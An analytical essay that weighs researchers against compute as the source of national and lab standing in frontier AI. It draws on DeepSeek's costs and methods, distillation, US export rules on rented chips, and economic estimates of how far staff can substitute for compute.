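DeepMind was founded in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Its London staff now help build Gemini, one of the world's strongest families of models, with colleagues in California and elsewhere. Britain is therefore at the frontier if Gemini is counted as partly British, but far behind it if Gemini is counted as solely American.

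MUFG's chart of Epoch AI's data shows two notable language models for Britain in 2025 and 104 for the United States, so the British count can't include much of Google DeepMind's output. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) assigns each system to the location of its authors' primary organisation, so its counts depend heavily on which office is considered primary. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* divides multinational models among the countries involved, but the United States and China still account for nearly all the training compute in its chart.

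We can't use a rule of this kind to work out how good British researchers would be without Google's chips. The table shows that the people, the hardware and the owner rarely belong to the same country.

| Model | Where its developers work | Who owns the chips | Who owns the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | London, California and elsewhere | Google | Google |
| OpenAI models at Stargate UAE | Mostly California | Probably G42 | OpenAI |
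| Falcon 180B | Abu Dhabi | Amazon | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mostly France | Mistral | Mistral |

By the estimate above, Google DeepMind used more compute at the end of 2025 than all of Europe had, so its London researchers don't lack compute. They show that researchers can do frontier work in a country with few chips if their lab's foreign owner supplies the compute. The British government can't count on that arrangement, because Google decides what the lab works on and where.

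Britain's reputation also rests more on the quality of its researchers than on their number. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers are in China and "a far smaller share" in Britain. No British university is among the ten that educated the most authors at NeurIPS 2025.

### Canada and South Korea

Canada has an even stronger claim to have started modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Richard Sutton in Alberta developed many of the ideas behind today's models. In 2012 Hinton and two students used only two gaming graphics cards to train the image-recognition network that led much of the field to take up deep learning. Google bought their company the next year. Canada's best-known developer of language models today is Cohere, in Toronto, whose models rank below Mistral's in the October ranking.

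This is some evidence against the view that great researchers are enough. It's weaker than it looks, because the famous names are a poor guide to how many people now in Canada can build a frontier model, and there is no good current count. Figures for Canadian compute are also poor. MUFG gives Canada 1.2 million installed servers, compared with 1.6 million in France, 2.7 million in Britain and 33.4 million in the United States, but these include servers of every kind, few of which contain AI chips.

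South Korea is harder to place because there are no figures for its working chips and researchers, so it is weak evidence for either side. MUFG's chart lists nine notable language models from South Korea in 2025 and six from Europe, so Korean companies clearly have people who can train models. But none of those companies had a better model than Mistral's in October 2026. Europe 2031 lists Korean projects of 3 gigawatts and 1 gigawatt, both of which have only been announced.

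### Whether either input is enough

Greenblatt's formula for the pace of improvement in AI methods suggests that a country would need a very large advantage in researchers or compute to make up for having very little of the other. A country with a hundredth of its rival's research compute would need about 43 times as many researchers to keep pace, while one with a hundredth of the researchers would need about 280 times the compute. No country is likely to have an advantage that large, though a country that copied from the leader would need less.

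There is moderately good evidence that strong researchers alone are not enough to put a country at the frontier of AI. Outside the United States and China, no locally owned lab has a frontier model, even in countries that produced some of the field's best scientists. Frontier work does happen in London, where researchers have enough chips, as one would expect if a lack of compute had been holding the others back.

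But labs short of chips are usually short of money too. According to 商傳媒, Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, about a tenth of what Epoch AI expects 1 gigawatt at Stargate UAE to cost. Google gave DeepMind access to money and a business with huge numbers of users, as well as chips. The French and British cases therefore fit the claim that capital determines a country's standing in AI about as well as they fit the claim that computing power does.

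Whether chips alone can raise a country's standing has hardly been tested. The Gulf's largest sites are only now opening, and local researchers have had little chance to use them, so it would be unfair to call them a failure of compute. A quarter of the chips in the first two Stargate buildings would give Emirati labs more than six times what Mistral used to train Large 4. If the labs got that share and their models still trailed France's two years later, that would be good evidence that a shortage of researchers was holding them back.

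Even then, energy and politics would affect the result. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. It ranks the United States and the UAE as the most competitive places to build, largely because major projects move fastest there, and Germany as the least competitive. The UAE's advantage has limits, since the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

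The UAE also needs American permission to get its chips. In return, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States, Reuters reports. Epoch AI infers from reported export agreements that G42, Oracle or both can buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, roughly what the first two buildings need. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Officials are now likely to spread the rest of the campus across the country and may put some of it underground. In *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, Alexander (2026) remains fairly optimistic about the region.

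Countries well beyond the Gulf also depend on American suppliers. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, tracks more than 170 national infrastructure and model projects. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of these projects rely on American firms. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, but neither had a model as good as Mistral's in October. Public money can buy chips quickly, but so far it hasn't brought either country close to the frontier.

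## DeepSeek and other labs that work with less compute

DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, is the usual example of a small, skilled team that worked with little compute. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests. DeepSeek had reported that training the model R1 was built on cost less than $6 million, and Nvidia's shares fell 17%, a loss of $600 billion, according to Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025). If reaching the frontier cost only that much, any rich country with a few hundred good researchers could do it.

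### What the $5.6 million bought

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that the final training run of V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, cost $5.576 million. The run took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining used 2.664 million of those hours, on a cluster of 2,048 GPUs that ran for just under two months. The remaining training took about 124,000 hours, mostly to let the model handle longer texts.

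The number of hours is credible. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token, so pretraining needed about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

To do that in 2.664 million hours, the chips had to run at about 17% of their rated 8-bit speed, near the bottom of the range that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to predict a similar total of 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. V3 was efficient, but the paper concludes that DeepSeek's design still follows the known scaling laws.

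DeepSeek said its $5.6 million figure for V3 left out earlier research and trial runs. The figure also excludes salaries, the cost of training R1, and the cost of an early R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

DeepSeek's total spending on compute was far higher. Zegart and Johnston cite expert estimates of about half a billion dollars, 90 times the cost of the final run. That would buy some 17,000 H100-equivalents at $30,000 each, the price implied by Epoch AI's cost estimate for Stargate UAE. This is only a rough guide to the size of DeepSeek's fleet, because chip prices have changed and the experts may have counted more than hardware. But it suggests that the final run, which used 2,048 chips, took up perhaps an eighth of the fleet.

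A fairer comparison with OpenAI is between the compute used to train individual models. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total and o1 about 4 × 10^25, ten times as much. The o1 figure is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later training added little compute.

Timing explains part of the difference. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and V3 that December. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, seven months would cut the compute a lab needed by a factor of 1.9, so a gap of about fivefold would remain. DeepSeek's skill, copying, or an error in the estimate for o1 could account for that gap.

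### V4 and the Kimi models

DeepSeek used more compute for its next major model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), released that April, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, pretraining took about 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as V3 and a little less than the estimate above for Mistral Large 4. DeepSeek judged from reasoning tests that V4 was still three to six months behind the best closed models, despite better methods and three times the compute.

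Moonshot has come closer to the frontier, but not with few chips. It released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026 and within days ran short of compute to serve its users. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions*, quote the company as promising all available compute to existing subscribers while it looked for more. Moonshot evidently had enough chips to train a near-frontier model but too few to sell it to everyone who wanted it. This is the weakness one would expect from Heim's argument about total compute.

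Many of the chips used to develop K3 were probably outside China. The news site The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to K3's development, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, which followed in October, also depends on those chips because it is K3 with further training (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). Moonshot's record is therefore weaker evidence that talent can replace compute than its location in China would suggest.

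Job advertisements also suggest that Chinese labs still expect to need hardware. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, found that DeepSeek was hiring for a data centre in Inner Mongolia and that Moonshot was hiring people to rent cloud compute and run its own data centres. Their best guess is that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pretraining large models.

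### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

Zegart and Johnston give more weight to DeepSeek's researchers. They looked up the publications and employers of the 223 people who wrote its first five papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. Most of the 49 had stayed in the United States for just a year.

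Johnston and Zegart updated the study for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, in *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*. Adding the V4 paper and one other raised the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 53.5% had worked only in China. Thirty-one people appeared on all seven papers.

They conclude that export controls and spending on compute are "necessary but insufficient", as their 2025 summary puts it, and that American policy neglects the competition for talent. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech*, a commentary on American education, goes further and describes the core of the rivalry as the conditions that produce leading technical talent, "not chips or subsidies".

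The Brookings piece also describes DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China", which fits badly with the Hoover data. Only ten of the 31 core authors have worked exclusively in China. The 80 authors with some American affiliation are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. DeepSeek shows that China can train many good researchers at home, but the company's most experienced people often trained partly abroad.

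The data also have weaknesses. The author lists include people who weren't researchers. Of V3's 197 authors, 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance. OpenAlex seems to have confused some authors with namesakes, since the American institutions it links to DeepSeek include Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and a maker of fuel cells. Such errors would exaggerate foreign experience and citation counts.

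Zegart and Johnston also compare DeepSeek's researchers with the 265 people listed on a paper about OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's core team had a median of 501 citations, against 338 for the OpenAI group. However, the OpenAI figure covers everyone listed, and the median for DeepSeek's own full list was 249. Citations are also a doubtful measure of skill at a company that hires young people. Wu and colleagues found that Chinese labs asked for an average of 1.6 years' experience and American labs for 5.5, though the Chinese figure rises to 3.4 if it includes only job advertisements that state a number.

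Even perfect data on DeepSeek's authors couldn't show that talent mattered more than compute, because an author list only shows who did the work. To measure what their skill contributed, we would need to know how the same people would have done with a tenth of the chips, or with ten times as many, and how a weaker team would have done with DeepSeek's cluster. The study also covers only one lab, which succeeded. No one would have studied a group of equally good researchers who had too few chips to train anything notable.

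Most of the Chinese researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced stayed in the United States, where labs have more chips and better models. This suggests that chips add something talent alone doesn't, but the comparison is rough because American labs also have more money and other good staff.

Johnston and Zegart's policy advice could still be right despite this objection, because a government may gain more from another hundred researchers than from another data centre even if compute explains most of the present gap. But DeepSeek's author lists don't establish that either.

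### Inventing cheaper methods

A lab with a tenth of its rival's compute can try to need less by inventing better methods, copying those of others, or training on the outputs of a stronger model. Epoch AI points out, in the essay that gives the estimates for R1 and o1, that an efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps the lab with less compute more than its rival. If both labs become twice as efficient, the tenfold difference remains.

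One of DeepSeek's inventions is multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs while it writes. A model produces one token at a time and uses all the earlier tokens to produce the next. To avoid recomputing the same numbers at each step, it stores two lists for every earlier token, a "key" used to find relevant tokens and a "value" that holds their content. In a long conversation, these lists fill the chip's memory, so the chip can serve fewer users at once.

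DeepSeek's method stores one short list in place of the long keys and values. If h is the model's internal description of a token, the steps are

c = W₁h (compress and store), then k = W₂c and v = W₃c (rebuild the key and value when needed).

The model learns the matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃ in training, so the compression loses little useful information. A small extra key records the token's position. V2, the 2024 model in which DeepSeek introduced the method, needed 93.3% less memory for this store than the company's previous large model. V4 compresses further. For a text of a million tokens, it needs 10% of the memory and 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor, V3.2, needed.

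Another DeepSeek invention, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. The usual method trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer would score, so that the model could learn from answers that beat the prediction. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to the same problem and compares them with one another. Each answer's training signal is

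(its score − the group's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose two answers out of eight are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answers a signal of about +1.7 and the wrong ones −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones. GRPO doesn't need a second network, which saves the memory and computation that network would use. DeepSeek still used GRPO for V4.

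Scarce computing power may have encouraged this kind of work, and a lab with smaller training runs also risks less when it tries an unusual design. But DeepSeek published both methods, so any American lab can use them.

Epoch AI doubts that poorer labs innovate faster than richer ones overall. Testing ideas takes compute, and some ideas, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, save more compute at larger scale. Richer labs can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It adds that Google and OpenAI, which both have abundant compute, developed transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

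Google and OpenAI also had many of the best researchers, which weakens that last piece of evidence. Their inventions could be due to compute or to talent.

### Copying published and leaked ideas

Repeating a discovery takes less compute than making it, because the second lab knows that the idea works and can skip many of the experiments that failed. It can learn the rest from papers, from gossip or by hiring someone who worked on the discovery.

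Epoch AI's best-documented case comes from biology. In 2020 Google DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, but gave only an outline of how it worked. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, with about half the compute. It scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. Reasoning models spread similarly. OpenAI kept its methods for o1 secret, but several labs built similar models within months, some with several times less compute.

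But using a copied idea takes time. Even a lab that understood a rival's model on the day of its release would need to train its own, which might take three months, while the rival kept making progress. Copying doesn't remove the need for experiments either. Chinese labs such as MiniMax and Z.ai still use more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

Epoch AI also argues that rich and poor labs copy each other's work, and that the rich ones may copy faster. It heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the idea of reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

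This probably understates the follower's advantage. A lab six months behind can use everything the leader discovered in that time, if it learns of it, while the leader can learn from other labs only what it hasn't already discovered. Secrecy limits this advantage, because American labs publish less than DeepSeek does and withhold the findings a follower most needs.

### Distillation

Distillation favours the poorer lab more clearly, because a model has little to learn from one that isn't stronger. A developer sends the stronger model, the "teacher", many questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own "student" model on the rest. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters the method is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly. In an early example, researchers at Shanghai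 Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve Alibaba's Qwen.

DeepSeek has shown how much smaller models can learn from a larger one by training several on R1's answers and testing them on AIME (a mathematics contest), MATH (easier contest problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

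| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student still gets most of the MATH problems right, but its score on GPQA is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. How much compute distillation saves therefore depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH.

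Epoch AI has less evidence of how much compute distillation saves across broad sets of tests. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from larger ones that are probably several times their size, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. But the small models do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold overall, but less than tenfold.

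Distillation doesn't require many examples. DeepSeek's student models learned from about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of conducting at least 10 million exchanges with its Claude models, which could have produced 100 billion tokens. Even that would be only 0.3% of the number DeepSeek used to pretrain V4. Distillation adds to pretraining but doesn't replace it or a lab's own reinforcement learning.

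Sources on the two sides disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese labs. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its own answer. Distillation also includes practices that take nothing from American labs. For example, DeepSeek made V4 by training separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then having one model learn from them all.

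The effects of losing access to American models may be better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have strengthened their safeguards against distillation, and Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5 partly for that reason, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google and Meta models for distillation, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026). Both reports suggest that the outputs of American models were quite valuable to Chinese labs.

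Z.ai's other response fits the case for talent better. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, the model will be a good example of researchers making up for a shortage of computing power.

### Whether the savings reach tenfold

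Epoch AI concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully make up the difference, and that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. It admits that its evidence is limited and that a large breakthrough could prove it wrong.

A lab that follows the leader might need much less compute, because separate savings multiply. If distillation (training on a rival's outputs) cut the compute it needed to a third, copying the rival's methods halved what remained, and the lab's own inventions saved another 40%, it would need a tenth of the leader's compute. None of these numbers is implausible. But the combined saving over the leader would probably be smaller, because distillation already copies some of the rival's methods and the leader's own inventions reduce the compute it needs too.

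DeepSeek's R1 is the best evidence against Epoch AI's view. By Epoch AI's own estimates, it matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests with a tenth of the training compute. Franzen reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index when it launched in October 2026. If a lead in compute mattered as much as Epoch AI believes, that should not have happened.

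DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's K3 are weaker evidence against the importance of compute than they first appear. OpenAI had announced a better model, o3, before R1 came out, so DeepSeek had matched the previous frontier. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much compute went into K3, and with chips rented abroad it may have been well over a tenth of what an American lab would use. The gap with the leading models is also wider on private tests than on public ones. The record so far suggests that a skilled lab with several times less compute can stay within a few months of the leaders by inventing, copying and distilling, but no lab has yet taken a general lead that way.

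### Moonshot after the rule on rented chips

The American rule on rented compute may give better evidence than any of these cases, because it could take chips away from labs while their staff stay the same.

The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued an interim final rule on remote access to GPUs that took effect on 19 November 2026 (BIS, 2026). Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres already serving such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

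The rule sets a low threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s, with linked data centres counted as one. In 2024, DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster almost three times the threshold.

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, The Business Times reports. KIberblick calculates that Moonshot's Kimi K4 would then not arrive until mid-2027. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

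If this forecast is right, compute matters a great deal to Moonshot. Under Greenblatt's formula, a lab's research pace halves if it loses 79% of its research compute, since 0.21^0.45 ≈ 0.5. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up just over a third of the compute available to Chinese firms. If Moonshot relied on them to the same extent, losing them would lengthen the interval to a little over seven months under the formula. For the forecast to hold, either Moonshot depends on foreign chips much more than the average Chinese firm, or researchers are worse at making up for lost compute than the formula implies. If they couldn't make up for it at all, losing half the chips would double the interval.

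The interval between releases is an imperfect measure of the pace of research, however. A final training run takes longer on fewer chips even if researchers develop ideas as quickly as before, and Moonshot could stay on schedule by training a smaller model. It could also release more updates like K3.1 Pro, which took three months. Without them, lengthening the interval between major models from six months to twelve would raise the average age of its newest major model from three months to six. Its average lag would therefore grow by three months even if each release came as close to the frontier as the last.

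The forecast also comes from unnamed people, some of whom may want the rule changed. It describes a complete loss of access, which hasn't happened. Commerce may grant licences, and Moonshot may find more chips in China. But some loss looks likely, since The Business Times also reports that Asian data centres are sounding out American customers to replace Chinese ones.

Even if Moonshot's releases slow down, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay came from the loss of chips. American labs tightened their safeguards against distillation at about the same time, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* treats the two as parts of one clampdown. Comparing Chinese labs could help. If those that mostly rented chips abroad fall behind those with their own data centres in China, while all face the same safeguards, lost compute will be the more likely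 cause.

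## Estimates of how far researchers can replace compute

How much the loss of rented chips would hurt Moonshot depends on how well its researchers can make up for missing compute. Greenblatt's formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures this, is exactly 1. Economists' estimates of σ, based on the spending of AI companies and on other industries, range from about 0 to about 2.6. At 0, extra researchers are useless without extra chips, while at 2.6 they can replace chips fairly easily.

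### What labs spend on chips and staff

Few AI companies publish what they spend on research. MiniMax and Z.ai had to when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Epoch AI compared their accounts with press reports about Anthropic.

| Spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute, including final runs | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
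| Inference compute | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion (30%), with all other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | Counted under staff | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |

The Anthropic figures are the least reliable. The total is calculated from a projected loss and projected revenue, and the $2.9 billion is what remains after subtracting compute, so it includes rent and legal fees as well as salaries. Even so, all three companies spent more on research compute than on people.

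Most of that compute went into experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of spending on research compute at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. For the two Chinese companies, they converted the FLOP needed to train each released model into chip-hours and priced each hour at $1.50 to $3. They assumed a company pays for a model about three months before releasing it.

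MiniMax's share is uncertain because around 40% of its final-run spending went to one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be at least 12%, similar to Z.ai's.

### From spending shares to elasticities

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if a lab gets as much research as it can for its money, the share of its budget spent on an input equals that input's elasticity. Elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the lab uses 1% more of the input.

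The proof compares the research gained from an extra dollar of compute with the research gained from an extra dollar of salary. If compute produced more, the lab would move money from salaries to compute until the two gains were equal. Suppose it ends up spending $70 on compute for every $30 on staff. Then 1% more compute costs 70 cents, and 1% more staff costs 30 cents. Since each extra cent buys the same amount of research, the added compute produces 70/30 times as much as the added staff. If 1% more of both raises output by 1% (economists call this constant returns to scale), compute accounts for 0.7 percentage points of the increase and staff for 0.3.

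To apply this to research on methods, we should leave out final training runs, because they produce a model rather than a discovery. Denain and Wu's shares imply that MiniMax spent about $110 million on experimental compute and $48 million on staff, while Z.ai spent about $160 million and $72 million. Compute's share was roughly 70% at both. If Anthropic's final runs took a tenth of its research compute, as OpenAI's did, compute's share there was at least 56%. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models.

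An elasticity of 0.7 is well above the 0.45 that Greenblatt's formula gives compute. Adding 10% more compute would raise MiniMax's research output by about 6.9%, while adding 10% more staff would raise it by about 2.9%. But the compute would cost more than twice as much as the staff. Spending shares can't be used to tell whether chips or researchers give more output per dollar, since the method assumes that the lab has already made the two returns equal.

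That assumption probably fails for Chinese labs. If a company can't get all the chips it wants at the going price, an extra chip is worth more to it than that price, so compute's share of its spending will understate how much compute matters. Z.ai's compute share is also too low because its accounts include fees to outside compute providers but not the servers it owns. The staff figures include people in sales and administration, which overstates researchers' share. But if a lab can't hire the few people it most wants, the share it spends on staff will understate how much talent matters. Cunningham and colleagues note that when companies don't minimise costs, the shares still reflect what their managers believe about each input.

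A budget from a single year is compatible with any value of σ, so to estimate σ we need to know how a lab's mix of chips and researchers changes when their prices do. If chips get cheaper relative to researchers and σ is above 1, the lab buys so many more chips that their share of its budget rises. Their share falls if σ is below 1 and stays the same if σ is exactly 1.

Comparing countries could work in the same way. Researchers cost less in China and good chips are harder to get, so if σ is below 1, Chinese labs should devote a larger share of their spending to compute than American labs do. The figures of 70% and "at least 56%" appear to support this, but the difference would disappear if half of Anthropic's $2.9 billion went on things other than staff, because its compute share would then be 72%.

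### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

The only direct estimates of σ for AI labs come from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, who used changes in prices over time. They start from a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experimental compute, L is the number of researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the function becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the same form as Greenblatt's formula. As σ approaches 0, the function approaches the fixed-proportions case.

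Research effort F then improves the quality of algorithms, A:

yearly improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here θ is a constant, φ describes whether new ideas become easier or harder to find as methods improve, and λ is below 1 if people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Whitfill and Wu estimated only σ.

If each lab minimises its costs, the production function implies that

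ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r),

where w is the cost of a researcher and r the price of a FLOP. Suppose researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute. A lab that responds by doubling its compute per researcher has a σ of 1. If it quadruples its compute per researcher, σ is 2, and if it changes nothing, σ is 0. So σ is the slope of a line fitted through the data.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Whitfill and Wu report 27 firm-years, though these dates add up to 25. Their headcounts come from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff. They took wages from company accounts for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI's early years, and filled the gaps from job advertisements and salary websites. They priced compute at the rental rate of the chips each lab was probably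 using, adjusted for speed.

The study had no figures for experimental compute, so it added up the training compute of each lab's notable models in a given year and divided by three, because The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024.

The first regression, which allows for lasting differences between labs, gave a σ of 2.58. Its standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. With the larger error, the 95% interval is roughly 1.3 to 3.9. On this evidence, compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

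Whitfill and Wu then changed what counts as an input. Researchers may need experiments close to the size of a frontier model, and these use more compute every time frontier models grow. The number of such experiments a lab can afford is

E = x × experimental compute ÷ training compute.

The factor x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a trial a thousandth of the size of the final run is enough to predict what will happen at full size, x is 1,000. Putting E in place of K adds a term to the regression:

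ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1−σ) × ln(training compute)

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that more researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more large experiments. With the larger standard error, though, σ could be as high as 0.7.

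The two results differ because a FLOP got cheaper while a frontier-scale experiment got more expensive. For example, if the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth but a frontier model needs 100 times as many FLOP, a frontier-scale experiment costs ten times as much as before. Over the period, labs' spending on compute grew relative to wages. If the input is plain compute, labs shifted their spending toward it as it got cheaper, as they would if it could substitute for researchers. If the input is frontier-scale experiments, they spent relatively more on it even though its price was rising, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

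Whitfill and Wu repeated the regressions with different samples and prices.

| Version | σ with compute as the input | σ with frontier-scale experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Using local wages to isolate changes in labour costs | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

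The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, with substitutes in one column and complements in the other. That is true of every row but the last, where σ in the substitutes column is 0.89. A value below 1 indicates complements, though the margin of error includes 1. The evidence that compute and researchers are substitutes therefore depends on how one prices compute.

The estimate of 2.58 may also be too high because chip prices were falling while labs enormously increased their training compute for other reasons. Labs did this partly because they had learned that bigger models work better and investors were willing to pay for them. A regression on 27 data points can easily attribute to cheaper chips what labs would largely have done anyway, which makes σ look too high. Whitfill and Wu also point out that if plain compute were the right input, adding training compute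 to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely.

### When experimental compute is always a third of training compute

These objections would favour the estimate near 0, but it also has a serious problem. Dividing training compute by three makes the ratio of experimental to training compute the same for every lab in every year, and that ratio determines the number of frontier-scale experiments. Whitfill and Wu concede in a footnote that they are in effect assuming this number never changed, and that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

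Suppose, for example, that compute halves in price relative to researchers, and a lab responds by doubling its experiments while keeping the same staff and the same size of final run. Its experimental compute per researcher has doubled, in proportion to the change in relative prices, so the true σ is 1. Whitfill and Wu, however, would still count the lab's experimental compute as a third of its training compute, which hasn't changed, so their regression would estimate σ at 0.

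Once the regression holds training compute fixed, the number of staff is the only quantity in the data that can respond to prices. The regression therefore cannot capture any substitution that takes the form of running more or fewer experiments. It accounts for 98% of the variation, but this figure overstates how good the fit is, since training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

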